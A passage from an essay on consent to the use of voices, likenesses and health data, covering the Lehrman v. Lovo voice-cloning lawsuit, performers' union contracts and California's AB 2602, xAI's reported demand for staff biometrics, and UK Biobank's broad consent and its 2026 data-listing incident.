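Oetken ruled narrowly on training, based on a gap in the complaint. The complaint said that Lovo had used the recordings to train Genny, but the actors never explained what training was, "even at a very high level of generality". A copyright in a sound recording includes several exclusive rights, such as the rights to duplicate the actual sounds and to rearrange them. Without that explanation, Oetken couldn't tell which of these rights Lovo was supposed to have infringed. He let the actors try again and suggested that fixing the problem might be "straightforward".

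Lovo had also claimed *fair use*, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission, but only in a single sentence, so Oetken held that it hadn't established the defence. He added that this didn't rule out fair use, and cited a California decision that training on books was fair use.

In a new complaint filed on 31 July 2025, the actors say that Lovo first converted its recordings, including theirs, into spectrograms and trained Genny on these to connect text with the sound of speech. They say it then made a separate neural network for each actor by one of two methods. In one, a model learns to generate speech that a second model, trained to detect generated speech, classifies as human. In the other, training adjusts the model to make the recordings it is given as probable as possible. Lehrman and Sage say that either method duplicates the recordings hundreds of thousands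 of times. They were relying on general knowledge of such systems, since Lovo's software is closed. If they are right, Lovo used their recordings to train both a base model and two fine-tuned voices.

Lovo answers in its *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that a spectrogram is a chart of a sound, not a copy of it. The actors compare making a spectrogram to converting one audio format into another. Lovo replies that people can listen to an MP3 but not to a graph. This distinction seems too simple, because an MP3 is also only a list of numbers until software plays it, and software can turn a detailed spectrogram back into speech. It is harder to say whether that speech would contain the "actual sounds" of the recording, as copyright law requires.

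In its fair use defense, Lovo uses the limits on the actors' consent as reasons why it could ignore those limits. A use is more likely to be fair if it has a different purpose from the original and doesn't damage the original's market. Lovo argues that its purpose was different partly because the actors never intended the recordings for training AI. It also argues that the recordings had no market to damage, because the actors had made them only for internal or academic use. The actors argue that the originals and the clones shared the purpose of producing commercial voice recordings, which is hard to reconcile with having supplied the originals for research and internal tests.

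Copyright isn't a very good way to describe what went wrong. If Lovo had hired a mimic to make new recordings, copyright law would not have covered the imitation, even though the actors might have had much the same complaint. And if the spectrogram argument succeeded, it would show only that Lovo hadn't infringed a particular property right, not that Lehrman had agreed to let Lovo sell a clone of his voice as Kyle Snow.

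### Three permissions in one sale

Lovo claimed that Fiverr's terms of service gave it all the rights it needed. The terms first grant a buyer who has paid all intellectual property rights in the work, including copyright, and the seller gives up any moral rights. But the next paragraph, on voice-overs, gives the buyer only "basic rights" to use the work "forever and for any purpose" except commercials and advertising spots on radio, television and the internet. The buyer has to buy "Commercial Rights" to promote a product and "Full Broadcast Rights" to use the recording in broadcast advertisements. Lovo conceded that it had bought neither.

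Oetken thought it plausible that the voice-over paragraph overrides the general one, so that the actors kept their copyrights and Lovo got only a licence. He also thought the private messages could plausibly narrow that licence further, although this might depend on facts not yet known, such as whether the parties accepted the terms before or after exchanging the messages.

The sale therefore contained three possible permissions:

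1. Lovo may do anything.
2. Lovo may do anything except advertise.
3. Lovo may do internal research, or test scripts for radio advertisements, and nothing else.

Under the second permission, Lovo would have had a decent case that it could train a model. The terms don't list training among the exceptions, presumably because the people drafting rules for voice-overs hadn't thought of it. Oetken didn't dispute that "any purpose" might cover training, but answered that the messages had plausibly replaced that wording. If so, the actors' claim that training was unlicensed rests largely on a few questions they happened to ask in chat. An actor who took the same job, trusted the buyer and asked nothing would be in a much weaker position.

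### Waiving everything and waiving something

"Fully permissioned" suggests that the actors had no claims left once they delivered the files and took the money. That would be a *blanket waiver*, which gives up all of a person's claims over the recordings at once.

There is a reasonable case for blanket waivers. They are easy to write, and a company that buys one won't have to track down an actor every time it has a new idea. If an adult may give up one claim, it seems she may give up many. Someone who knowingly sells everything for a price she likes has no obvious complaint when the buyer uses what it bought.

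In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill defend a narrower kind of waiver. People already have obligations to each other, such as not cutting each other open or revealing each other's secrets. On this view, consent sets aside some of these obligations for a certain purpose and leaves the others in place. A patient who agrees to have her appendix removed lets a surgeon make the necessary incision, but she hasn't agreed to unrelated incisions or to let just anyone operate.

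A blanket waiver permits any use the seller hasn't reserved, while a specified waiver permits only the uses he has allowed. This makes the specified waiver much better suited to a technology that keeps creating new uses for old recordings. Because Lehrman allowed only academic research, he didn't need to foresee the sale of his cloned voice as "Kyle Snow" to withhold permission for it.

Manson and O'Neill's view also explains why the actors could give valid consent without understanding machine learning, as long as they had an honest and clear account of what they were permitting. According to the complaint, neither actor had any idea what speech synthesis was. That wouldn't have mattered if Lovo had done only what it described, but it matters a great deal if Lovo intended another use and didn't disclose it.

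One difficulty is that a purpose can be vague. Suppose Lovo had used Lehrman's recordings in an experiment to learn which training method worked best, and then built its product entirely from other people's voices. That seems to be research, even though Lovo profited from it. Now suppose it had trained Genny's base model on his recordings and sold the model without ever offering his voice. According to the complaint, academic voice research is a defined field that excludes commercial models. If so, Lovo would have broken its promise. But if the employee had written only "research", it would be less clear whether it had, because a start-up can describe nearly all its engineering that way.

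This difficulty seems resolvable. When one party knows far more than the other about what a word might cover, it's fair to hold that party to what the other would reasonably have understood. Lovo knew its business was cloning voices, while the actors thought they were dealing with a researcher and someone testing advertisements. The scope problem, that nobody can list a model's outputs in advance, doesn't apply here either, because Lovo could hardly have failed to foresee the product it sells.

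Another difficulty is that a waiver matters only if there is a duty to waive. If Lovo had no duty to leave the recordings out of a training set, it didn't need permission to include them. New York law clearly prohibits selling someone's voice without written consent. It is much less clear that it prohibits training a base model that never produces that voice, because the law concerns recognisable uses in advertising or trade. Copyright law might have created such a duty, but the court never decided whether it did. The moral case for a duty is stronger. Like the car borrowed while its owner was on holiday, the recordings were the actors' to lend, even if using them did no harm.

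### Does the company owe anything afterwards?

Some critics think that describing consent as a waiver is incomplete, because a waiver only removes obligations, while the person who accepts consent often takes on new ones.

The philosopher Henry Richardson makes this kind of argument about medical research in *Moral Entanglements* (2012). A volunteer lets researchers scan her body, which would invade her privacy without her permission. If the scan shows what looks like a tumour, the researchers can't ignore it, even if the consent form doesn't mention tumours. By accepting access to a part of her life where she is vulnerable, they have become partly responsible for what they find there.

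A voice company is in a somewhat similar position. Once it has a good clone of an actor's voice, it can make the clone say anything, and so can anyone who steals the model. The company seems to owe the actor reasonable security, a warning if the model is stolen, and an honest answer if he asks where his voice has been used. The fact that he gave up his claim against being copied doesn't explain these duties. Some of them, such as the duty to keep the clone secure, couldn't have existed before the clone was made.

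A defender of the waiver view can reply that a well-drafted waiver would include all this. Lehrman could have permitted research on condition that Lovo kept the files secure, told him about any breach and deleted everything at the end. If Lovo broke a condition, the permission would lapse. A company would also know what it had taken on, which Richardson's theory leaves unclear. A voice is also different from a tumour, and it's not obvious how much continuing care anyone owes to a person who sold 104 audio files for $1,200.

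The reply shows that waivers and continuing duties are compatible, but it doesn't help people who have no such waiver, which will be most people who sell recordings on a freelance website. Lehrman was more careful than many. He asked for a written guarantee and worried that someone might edit the audio to rearrange his words, but he had no way of knowing that he should ask about model weights. Few people would hire a lawyer for a job that pays $1,200, and a freelancer may not have the power to insist on better terms anyway.

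So the disagreement is largely about what a company owes the donor when the contract doesn't address the issue, and the critics seem right about this. The company knows the risks and controls the files, so it should have to protect the donor unless the two clearly agree otherwise. Defenders of the waiver can accept this if they stop treating the waiver as a complete account of the relationship. European data protection law already takes a similar approach, since it requires companies to keep personal data secure whether or not the person consented to its use.

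### The bankruptcy

On 27 May 2026 Lovo filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, the American procedure in which a trustee gathers and sells a company's property to pay its creditors. Lovo's lawyers told the court in its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) that the filing automatically stopped the lawsuit and any attempt to enforce an earlier judgment or take control of the company's property. Oetken stayed the case the next day and cancelled all its deadlines, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026). He had been due to hear arguments on the training claim on 16 June. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's list of posts about the case ends with the stay and includes no decision on that claim.

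Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). A bankrupt company would not normally have assets worth nearly fourteen times its liabilities, so the liabilities figure presumably leaves out most of what Lovo might have owed the actors and the larger class of donors they hoped to represent. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* nonetheless described it as a "no-asset" case, in which creditors should expect little or nothing.

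Lovo's promise to Lehrman may therefore be worth almost no money. The actors can ask for a share of whatever the trustee collects, but they never got a judgment fixing how much Lovo owed them.

The promise also restricted what Lovo could do with the recordings, and the form of the consent would matter if Lovo went bankrupt. A trustee can usually sell a company's property, which might include its software and trained models. The US Bankruptcy Code limits the sale of some personal information, but the limit protects a company's customers, not the people whose voices it sold. Someone who bought the Kyle Snow voice would have promised Lehrman nothing. If Lehrman had given Lovo a blanket waiver in return for a promise of good behaviour, he would probably have a claim against the bankrupt company and very little against the buyer.

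If he waived only the claims that academic research required him to waive, he can still bring the others against anyone. A new owner who sold his voice in New York would need his written consent, just as Lovo did. Lovo's subscribers already face the same legal risk, as Oetken noted when he let the consumer protection claim proceed. A waiver limited in this way can therefore protect a donor even after the company that received it no longer exists.

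Continuing duties are more likely to go unmet, because somebody has to carry them out. A company without staff can't guard a model or warn an actor that someone has stolen it. Lehrman could have asked for a clause requiring Lovo to delete his clone before closing, but bankruptcy law generally lets a trustee abandon a contract that neither side has finished performing. Lehrman would then have another claim for money that the company couldn't pay.

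## Performers' contracts: when a signature is not a free choice

Paul Lehrman questioned his buyer and got a written promise. Many performers instead get a standard contract that includes a clause about digital replicas, and they can sign it or lose the job. Consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, but people can freely accept a hard bargain. If needing the money made consent invalid, hardly anyone could validly accept a job, because most people need to work. So a performer's signature is invalid only if something besides that need is wrong with it.

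### When California won't enforce a replica clause

California addressed this with a bill known as AB 2602, which is now the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services, so it covers far more people than actors. A clause in such a contract is unenforceable if all of these are true:

1. The clause lets the other party create and use a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work she would otherwise have done in person.
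2. The clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented her in the way the statute requires.

A lawyer counts as representation only if the lawyer negotiated the replica rights for the performer and the performer signed or initialled a document that states the commercial terms clearly and conspicuously. A union, unlike an agent, also counts if it represents people who do that kind of work and its collective agreement expressly addresses digital replicas.

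Suppose a production company hires a narrator for one day to record a museum's audio guide. She has no lawyer and no union. The contract lets the company make a replica of her voice and use it "for any purpose, in any medium, forever". Instead of calling her back, the company has the replica record a casino advertisement. Although the clause is vague, the statute still lets the company rely on it for uses that fit both the contract's terms and the fundamental character of the original recording. Those uses would probably include a correction to the museum's opening hours, but almost certainly not the casino advertisement. The rest of the contract stands, and she keeps her fee.

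Suppose the contract instead lets the company use the replica for new audio guides to the same museum until 2030. This clause is enforceable, even though she still has no lawyer or union. She may have hated the clause and signed because her rent was due, but that makes no difference under the statute.

The casino clause would also have been enforceable if a lawyer had negotiated it for her and the terms were conspicuous. AB 2602 therefore requires either a specific description or representation, but not both. It mostly protects people who didn't know what they were signing. It doesn't help someone who understands exactly what she is giving up but has no decent alternative. This may be sensible as a general rule of contract law, because courts can't easily measure how badly someone needed a job, but it leaves the problem of voluntariness largely unsolved.

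The statute also leaves out training, which the original bill covered. As introduced in February 2024, the California Legislature's *Contracts against public policy* (2024) applied to clauses that let a company train generative AI on a person's voice and likeness, as well as to clauses about replicas. It also required contracts to define all the proposed uses in detail; the enacted version requires less detail. The Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and a California State Assembly committee took up many of its requests, though this doesn't prove that the studios got training removed. New York passed a nearly identical law in December 2024, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

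In both states, then, these laws don't protect a performer without representation who signs one vague sentence allowing a company to train a base model on her recordings.

### Terms that nobody can sign away

A union can protect performers from pressure to accept poor terms by negotiating a *collective agreement*, which sets minimum terms for everyone it covers. In *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944), the US Supreme Court held that employers can't use individual contracts to undercut such an agreement. If an actor offers to license her replica for half the minimum fee, the producer still owes her the full minimum, so he has no reason to push her to accept less.

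SAG-AFTRA, the main American union for screen and radio performers, has separate agreements for different kinds of work. Its summary of the commercials contracts that took effect in April 2025 lists much stricter rules than those in AB 2602 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Producers must give a reasonably specific description of the intended use and get the performer's consent in a standard rider or a separate signed document. They must also delete every copy of the replica within 90 days of losing the right to keep it.

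The most useful contract term for keeping consent voluntary applies when a producer first asks for a replica on the day of the recording. The performer may refuse in good faith. The producer may then end her engagement but must still pay her for the day.

The current film and television agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists its new terms, some of which are weaker than those for commercials.

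| | Commercials | Film and television |
|---|---|---|
| Training generative AI on performances | The union must consent. | The producer must notify the union, and meet if asked, when it sells a licence to an unaffiliated company to train a public, commercial system. |
| Minimum pay for a replica | 1.5 session fees for each commercial, with exceptions | The day rate, plus residuals where they would normally apply, for a replica that the producer didn't make |
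| Sale of the replica | The new owner must follow the same AI rules. | The original producer stays responsible unless the union approves the new owner. |
| Synthetic performers who resemble nobody | The producer pays into the union's benefit funds. | The producer must bargain with the union and show "significant additional value". |

The rules on sale address a problem Lehrman faced after Lovo's bankruptcy. His cloned voice could pass to a buyer who had promised him nothing. The synthetic performer rule for film is weaker than it looks. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported that the two sides never defined "significant additional value". The studios also refused to pay a fee for each synthetic performer. In video games, Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) says performers still bargain individually over pay for some replicas.

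The agreements differ widely on training. SAG-AFTRA described the commercials rule as its first restriction on training generative AI with performers' work. The rule gives the veto to the union, so a performer can't consent to training on her own, and one who objects has to hope that her union does too. Under the new term, film actors don't have even a collective veto, and a studio doesn't have to notify anyone if it trains its own model or gives the recordings away.

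It would be a stretch to say that each SAG-AFTRA member consented to the union's film agreement. Members ratified it on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% of the returned ballots (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). But only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, Associated Press, 2026), so about 17% of all eligible members voted yes. Some who didn't vote were probably content with the deal, since everyone expected it to pass. The agreement is better understood as a limit on what producers may ask of members, who then decide individually whether to allow a replica. That reading doesn't fit the training rule, which leaves members no individual decision. Citizens' assemblies on voice data face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

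### Equity's ballot and its letter

Equity, the British performers' union, held an indicative ballot in December 2025 in which members voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). An indicative ballot tests support for industrial action without authorising it. A producer can easily replace one actor who won't be scanned, but not most of a cast.

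On 30 November 2026 Equity published an open letter to the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy. The signatories, including Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench, asked for "personality rights" that would let performers, politicians and the public object to unauthorised AI replicas, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Equity counted more than 5,000 of its members among the signatories, and Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, put the total above 6,000. The signatories also accused AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works to train their models", as quoted in The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026).

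British law gives people no general right over their own likeness, and the signatories have a good case for creating one. But they went too far in writing that no protections are in place, since data protection law covers some uses of a recording and the law of passing off covers some false endorsements.

Such a right would mainly help people who were never asked for consent. It would do less for an actor offered a standard contract, because producers will add a waiver if she can sign the right away. Actors address that problem more directly when they threaten to refuse scanning as a group.

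### Twenty voice actors

Most voice actors work outside these agreements. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed 20 professionals in the United States for about an hour each. They recruited participants by email but don't say whom they contacted. The participants had 4 to 20 years' experience, and very few had support from a lawyer or a union.

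Participants feared that clients would clone their voices from auditions, or would use AI for small corrections instead of rehiring them. They also worried that their voices would be used in scams, pornography and political messages. The PRAC3 framework therefore adds privacy, reputation and accountability to the more familiar demands for consent, credit and compensation. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 film and television agreement has since limited producers' use of audition recordings to casting, but it doesn't help someone who auditions for an anonymous client on a freelance website.

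One participant was the original male voice of a large technology company's voice assistant. His contract let the company use the recordings "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity", and he signed it without a lawyer. He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company was renting his voice to other firms. He has since renegotiated, but says the old deal still keeps his pay down. On another job, his agent asked the client to confirm that it wouldn't use the recordings for AI. When the client refused, he and his agent turned the work down.

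Another participant described an audiobook narrator who never saw the contract exhibit that allowed voice replication, because the publisher signed it. The narrator therefore didn't consent to replication at all.

Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer the email, and the researchers heard only the actors' side. Some incidents are also unconfirmed. One participant heard a political advertisement in what sounded like her own voice, which could have been a clone, a human with a similar voice or a coincidence. Sharma and colleagues' table of reported incidents also includes a scam call with a child's cloned voice, which they mark as hypothetical. But the interviews are decent evidence that contracts like these exist, and that an actor with an agent and other offers can refuse one more easily than a newcomer.

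### The argument from power

The American privacy scholar Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even careful, well-informed people can't protect their privacy by making one decision at a time. They deal with too many organisations, and the harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when each was given. A voice actor might provide a demo reel, a few auditions and an audiobook, none of them worth refusing a job over, and together these would be more than enough to make a good clone. The dilemma in Solove's title arises because he doesn't think the law should simply override people's choices either, since this would often be paternalistic.

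In *Consent as a Free Pass* (2020), Elettra Bietti argues that digital platforms use consent to legitimise practices that their own power has shaped, and that better information wouldn't fix this because the background conditions are unjust. An actor who finds most of her work through one or two platforms can read every word of their terms and still have to accept them because she can't find enough work elsewhere.

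Bietti's argument may rule out consent that is valid. ElevenLabs is far more powerful than most people whose voices it copies, but Michael Caine's consent was presumably valid, because he could have said no without losing much. Unequal power seems to undermine consent when one side uses it to get terms that the other would have refused if she had a decent alternative, not whenever the two sides are unequal.

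A better argument for fixed terms holds even if everyone's consent is valid. Suppose ten narrators would all rather keep replica clauses out of their contracts. Each knows that if she refuses, the producer will hire one of the other nine. So each rationally signs, and all ten end up with a clause none of them wanted. Mill made a similar point about working hours in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). If workers would all be better off with a nine-hour day, but each gains by working ten while the others work nine, they may need a law to get what they want. Such a law enforces the workers' own judgment, which is a good answer to the charge of paternalism if most of the people bound by it want it.

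Union rules can block deals that some performers want. SAG-AFTRA's membership rules prohibit members from licensing their replicas for non-union work, even if a member wants to help with a friend's small film or needs the money. A newcomer might gladly accept half the minimum fee for a first credit. If replicas of union members become expensive, producers may use non-union performers or synthetic ones instead, and the people who lose work may not be those who wanted the rules.

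These costs vary a lot from one contract term to another. A minimum fee directly raises the price of hiring someone. A duty to keep the replica secure, or to delete it when the licence ends, costs an honest producer very little and is hard for a lone actor to negotiate. The case for making deletion and security non-waivable is therefore much stronger than the case for a high minimum fee. The case for a total ban on non-union licences is the weakest of the three.

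A defender of consent could argue that performers mostly need better disclosure, and much of the interview evidence supports this. The performer who voiced the assistant regretted not having a lawyer, and the audiobook clause did harm because the narrator never saw it. If companies had to put replica and training clauses on the first page in plain English, performers with other options could bargain or leave, and companies with bad terms might start losing people. That would be a big, inexpensive improvement, though it wouldn't do much for a performer whose possible clients all use the same clause.

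### Faces and voices as a job requirement

An employee usually has more to lose by refusing than a freelancer does. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly asked staff for their faces and voices to help train animated avatars. Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data* summarised a report in the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters had reviewed internal documents. xAI responded to a request for comment with "Legacy Media Lies", which doesn't address the details.

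The employees were "AI tutors", who improve chatbots by, for example, rating their answers. xAI asked them to sign a form granting it a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use their likeness, which it could pass on to others. At a meeting in April, a company lawyer explained the project, but nobody told the tutors whether they could opt out. A week later they received a notice that described data on their likeness as "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission". About three months later, xAI launched two avatars, including Ani, an anime-style companion that users can put in lingerie and prompt to make explicit sexual remarks. Some of the tutors were reportedly put off by how sexualised Ani was.

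Philosophers who write about coercion often distinguish offers from threats. An offer gives someone a new option, while a threat makes her worse off for refusing than she is entitled to be. If xAI had advertised for people willing to record their faces, that would have been an offer, which anyone could have ignored. But the tutors already had jobs, and telling them that recording was now required looks like a threat unless it was part of the work they had accepted.

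xAI could point out that American employers can usually change what a job involves, and that an employee who dislikes the change can leave. But an ordinary duty ends when she leaves, and a perpetual licence to her face doesn't. Someone who signed to keep her job for another month would have given up her likeness for good. If the report is accurate, the tutors' signatures were probably not valid consent.

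Better disclosure would have helped somewhat, since the tutors could have known about Ani before they signed, but they would still have had no safe way to refuse.

AB 2602 probably wouldn't help them either, because Ani isn't recognisable as any particular tutor and so isn't a digital replica under the statute. If no lawyer or union had negotiated for the tutors, the bill as introduced might well have covered the form, because it applied to training and the licence hardly defined its uses. European regulators are stricter about employers. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers an employee's consent unlikely to be free in most cases, because she may reasonably fear the consequences of refusing.

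An employer can still get valid consent to record its staff if it asks for volunteers, pays them separately and doesn't tell their managers who declined. xAI could also have hired actors.

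## UK Biobank: broad consent and a body that controls access

xAI reportedly asked its tutors to sign a licence with no end date and almost no limits. Medical researchers have often asked for nearly as much from volunteers who were free to refuse.

A *biobank* stores blood, tissue and other samples, and information about the people who gave them. A frozen sample can last for decades, and researchers keep inventing new tests for it. Someone who gave blood in 1990 could hardly make an informed decision about having her whole genome read, because nobody could read one yet. So biobanks had to work out, long before voice companies did, what a person can agree to in advance.

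### Blood from the Havasupai

The Havasupai, a Native American tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, have high rates of diabetes. From 1990, members gave blood to researchers from Arizona State University who hoped to find a genetic cause. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia. The tribe found out in 2003, after a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a student's presentation at the university and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. The migration research especially offended many Havasupai, who believe that their people originated in the canyon.

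The tribe and some of its members sued. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the remaining blood and provide other help, as Amy Harmon reported in the New York Times. No court decided whether the consent was valid.

The donors had signed a form permitting research on the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders", and Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the work, maintained that she had permission for more than diabetes research. Read literally, the form covers schizophrenia, but it can't cover migration, which isn't a disorder. Even for schizophrenia, the wording is poor evidence of what the donors meant to allow, because the researchers had talked to the tribe about diabetes and many donors spoke English as a second language.

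A clearer consent form would have helped with this, but researchers could still have used the stored blood in a new study without anyone else asking whether the tribe would object. A clearer form also wouldn't have helped the Havasupai who never gave blood. A finding about the tribe's origins concerns them too, and they had no chance to consent or refuse.

### What UK Biobank's participants agreed to

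Under *broad consent*, a person agrees once to a wide class of future uses, and a committee or institution then decides whether to allow each one.

UK Biobank, a British charity, is probably the best-known example. Between 2006 and 2010 it recruited 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 69. Each visited an assessment centre, answered questions about health and lifestyle, let staff take measurements, and gave samples. According to UK Biobank's (2026) report on its data security, they agreed to let the charity follow their health through their medical records, and to let researchers in universities or companies anywhere in the world use the data for "health-related research in the public interest". The consent has no end date, and it applies even after a participant dies or loses mental capacity.

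A researcher who wants the data has to get through several stages:

1. The institution must show a record of genuine health research. It can't be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions.
2. Staff check the background of each researcher, who must belong to a recognised research organisation.
3. The researchers describe their project and confirm that it is health-related and in the public interest. Ethox, an ethics centre at Oxford University, reviews applications. UK Biobank's Access Committee refers some of them to its ethics advisers or to a panel of participants.
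4. The institution signs a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, which it can't negotiate. It may use the data only for the approved project and may not sell them or pass them on. It must report every year, publish its findings, return its results to UK Biobank and delete the data when the project ends, normally after three years.

The researchers don't need separate approval from an outside ethics committee. As the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026) explains, such a committee approved UK Biobank as a whole in 2021, and the charity grants access to each project under that approval.

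Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason, at one of three levels.

| Level | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Letters and emails from UK Biobank | Research on samples and data, including new entries in medical records |
| No further access | Contact, and new information from medical records | Research on the samples and data that UK Biobank already holds |
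| No further use | All future research; UK Biobank destroys the samples | Results of studies that researchers have already done |

About 10,000 people have asked for no further contact, and about 2,000 have withdrawn completely.

### Agreeing to a system

The usual objection to broad consent is that nobody can be informed about research that doesn't exist yet. A UK Biobank participant who signed in 2007, for example, couldn't have considered two later changes. About a decade after participants joined, funders decided to pay for sequencing all their genomes. In 2016 and 2017, the Access Committee also began to let researchers explore the data without the specific question it had previously required.

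Defenders of broad consent reply that participants agree to a system of governance rather than to a list of studies. A participant can understand what the research is for, who decides, what rules bind the researchers and how to leave. People often competently delegate decisions like this. For example, someone can make an informed gift to a famine charity without choosing which village gets the grain.

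This reply seems correct, but it changes what the participant needs to know. If she is relying on a committee, she should know how often it refuses applicants and whether anyone checks what researchers do after it approves them. Most people who sign a consent form probably don't know either of these things.

Broad consent also has a practical justification. UK Biobank has approved several thousand projects, and asking every participant about each one would be impractical. Many would stop answering, and those who continued might differ from the rest in ways that distorted the results. About 57,000 participants have died and can't be asked.

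Broad consent is also much narrower than the blanket permission that Lovo claimed to have bought on Fiverr. A UK Biobank participant who permits health research still has grounds for complaint if anyone uses her data for something else. The European Data Protection Board holds that broad consent can't cover all future research on health data and must be limited to defined areas of research, with extra safeguards.

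A less familiar problem is that people change after they consent. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old gives blood and lets researchers follow her medical records indefinitely. By the time she is 40, those records include an abortion, a period of depression and treatment for addiction. She might well refuse if asked again, but nobody asks. She can still withdraw, but she has to remember that she signed up, and she has probably forgotten.

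One remedy is to limit access to future records to about five years, then ask the participant for consent again. If the biobank can't find her, it keeps the data it already has and stops collecting more. Researchers would lose some long-term follow-up, which is much of what makes a biobank valuable.

UK Biobank reduces the problem by collecting only coded entries, such as diagnoses, not doctors' letters or notes. For years, participants' consent also wasn't enough to get most of their GP records into the study, because GPs control those records and most hadn't released them. The government approved researchers' access to coded GP data only in February 2026, making NHS England legally liable for the data, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026).

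Unlike a medical record, a voice recording doesn't gain new private information over time, but people can do new things with it. An actor who recorded an audiobook in 2010 gave her publisher a performance, and the same files are now more than enough to make a convincing clone of her voice. The case for asking for her consent again therefore depends less on how many years have passed than on whether the technology has changed. Digital platforms where people can revise their permissions make asking fairly easy.

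### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese consumer marketplace. Staff looked through more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer the records of individual participants. One of these described data on all 500,000 participants.

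UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, apologised to participants. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, he told them that their "personally identifying information" was safe, that Alibaba had quickly removed the listings, and that he had been advised that nobody had bought anything. He blamed a clear breach of contract by three academic institutions with approved access.

The government announced the incident on 23 April. Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, called it an unacceptable abuse of the charity's data and of participants' trust. He also reassured MPs that the data came only from volunteers who had explicitly agreed to its use. They had, but only to health research by approved researchers, which does not cover a sale on a shopping site. Lovo made a similar mistake when it treated permission for research as an answer to a complaint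 about selling cloned voices.

The charity's Oversight Committee gave a more complicated account in June. At Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export data, then advertised them. A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had done much the same. UK Biobank traced the remaining listing to a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital shared with China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that Chao-Yang reviewed had gone to a different project in Shanghai, and nobody has explained the mismatch. UK Biobank banned all four hospitals. It relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts, which it mostly couldn't verify.

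The committee believed that nobody bought the data. But a contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of participants' records linked to the Tongji listing, so at least one seller could apparently supply such records.

The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* overstated what was listed. The data UK Biobank identified were tables of information such as diagnosis codes, and it has never let anyone download whole genome sequences. Since 2024 nearly all researchers have had to work on its online platform, which also blocked downloads of other original files. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. The people who exported the data apparently altered the files enough to get past the block.

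Older copies are probably a bigger problem. From 2012 to 2024, UK Biobank let researchers on more than 4,000 projects download data to their own computers. By June, about 700 institutions whose contracts have ended hadn't confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Other researchers had accidentally put participants' data online when they published their code. According to The Next Web, UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices about this to GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the second half of 2025.

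By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed it, out of about 425,000 whom UK Biobank could contact. The charity can reasonably take so few requests as a sign of support. But withdrawal can't recover a copy that someone has already taken, so some people may have stayed because leaving seemed pointless.

UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers on the day of Murray's statement. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a plan to reopen it in stages from September, at first without downloads. Later in the year, staff would begin to manually check files being taken off the platform, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Institutions would regain access only if they had complied with the rules on training, annual reports and deleting old data.

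The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October Collins wrote that an independent security firm had found it secure, but that he was still waiting for approval from the government and national health data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). In late November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to hear about the "staged reopening".

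Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the incident to argue that reviewing researchers before they get access isn't enough, and that institutions must keep overseeing data for as long as anyone uses them. The facts support this. Nobody has shown that the Access Committee approved a bogus project, and in two of the three cases the person who exported the data wasn't on the approved project, so even perfect vetting of applicants might not have prevented the listings.

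### Applying the model to faces and voices

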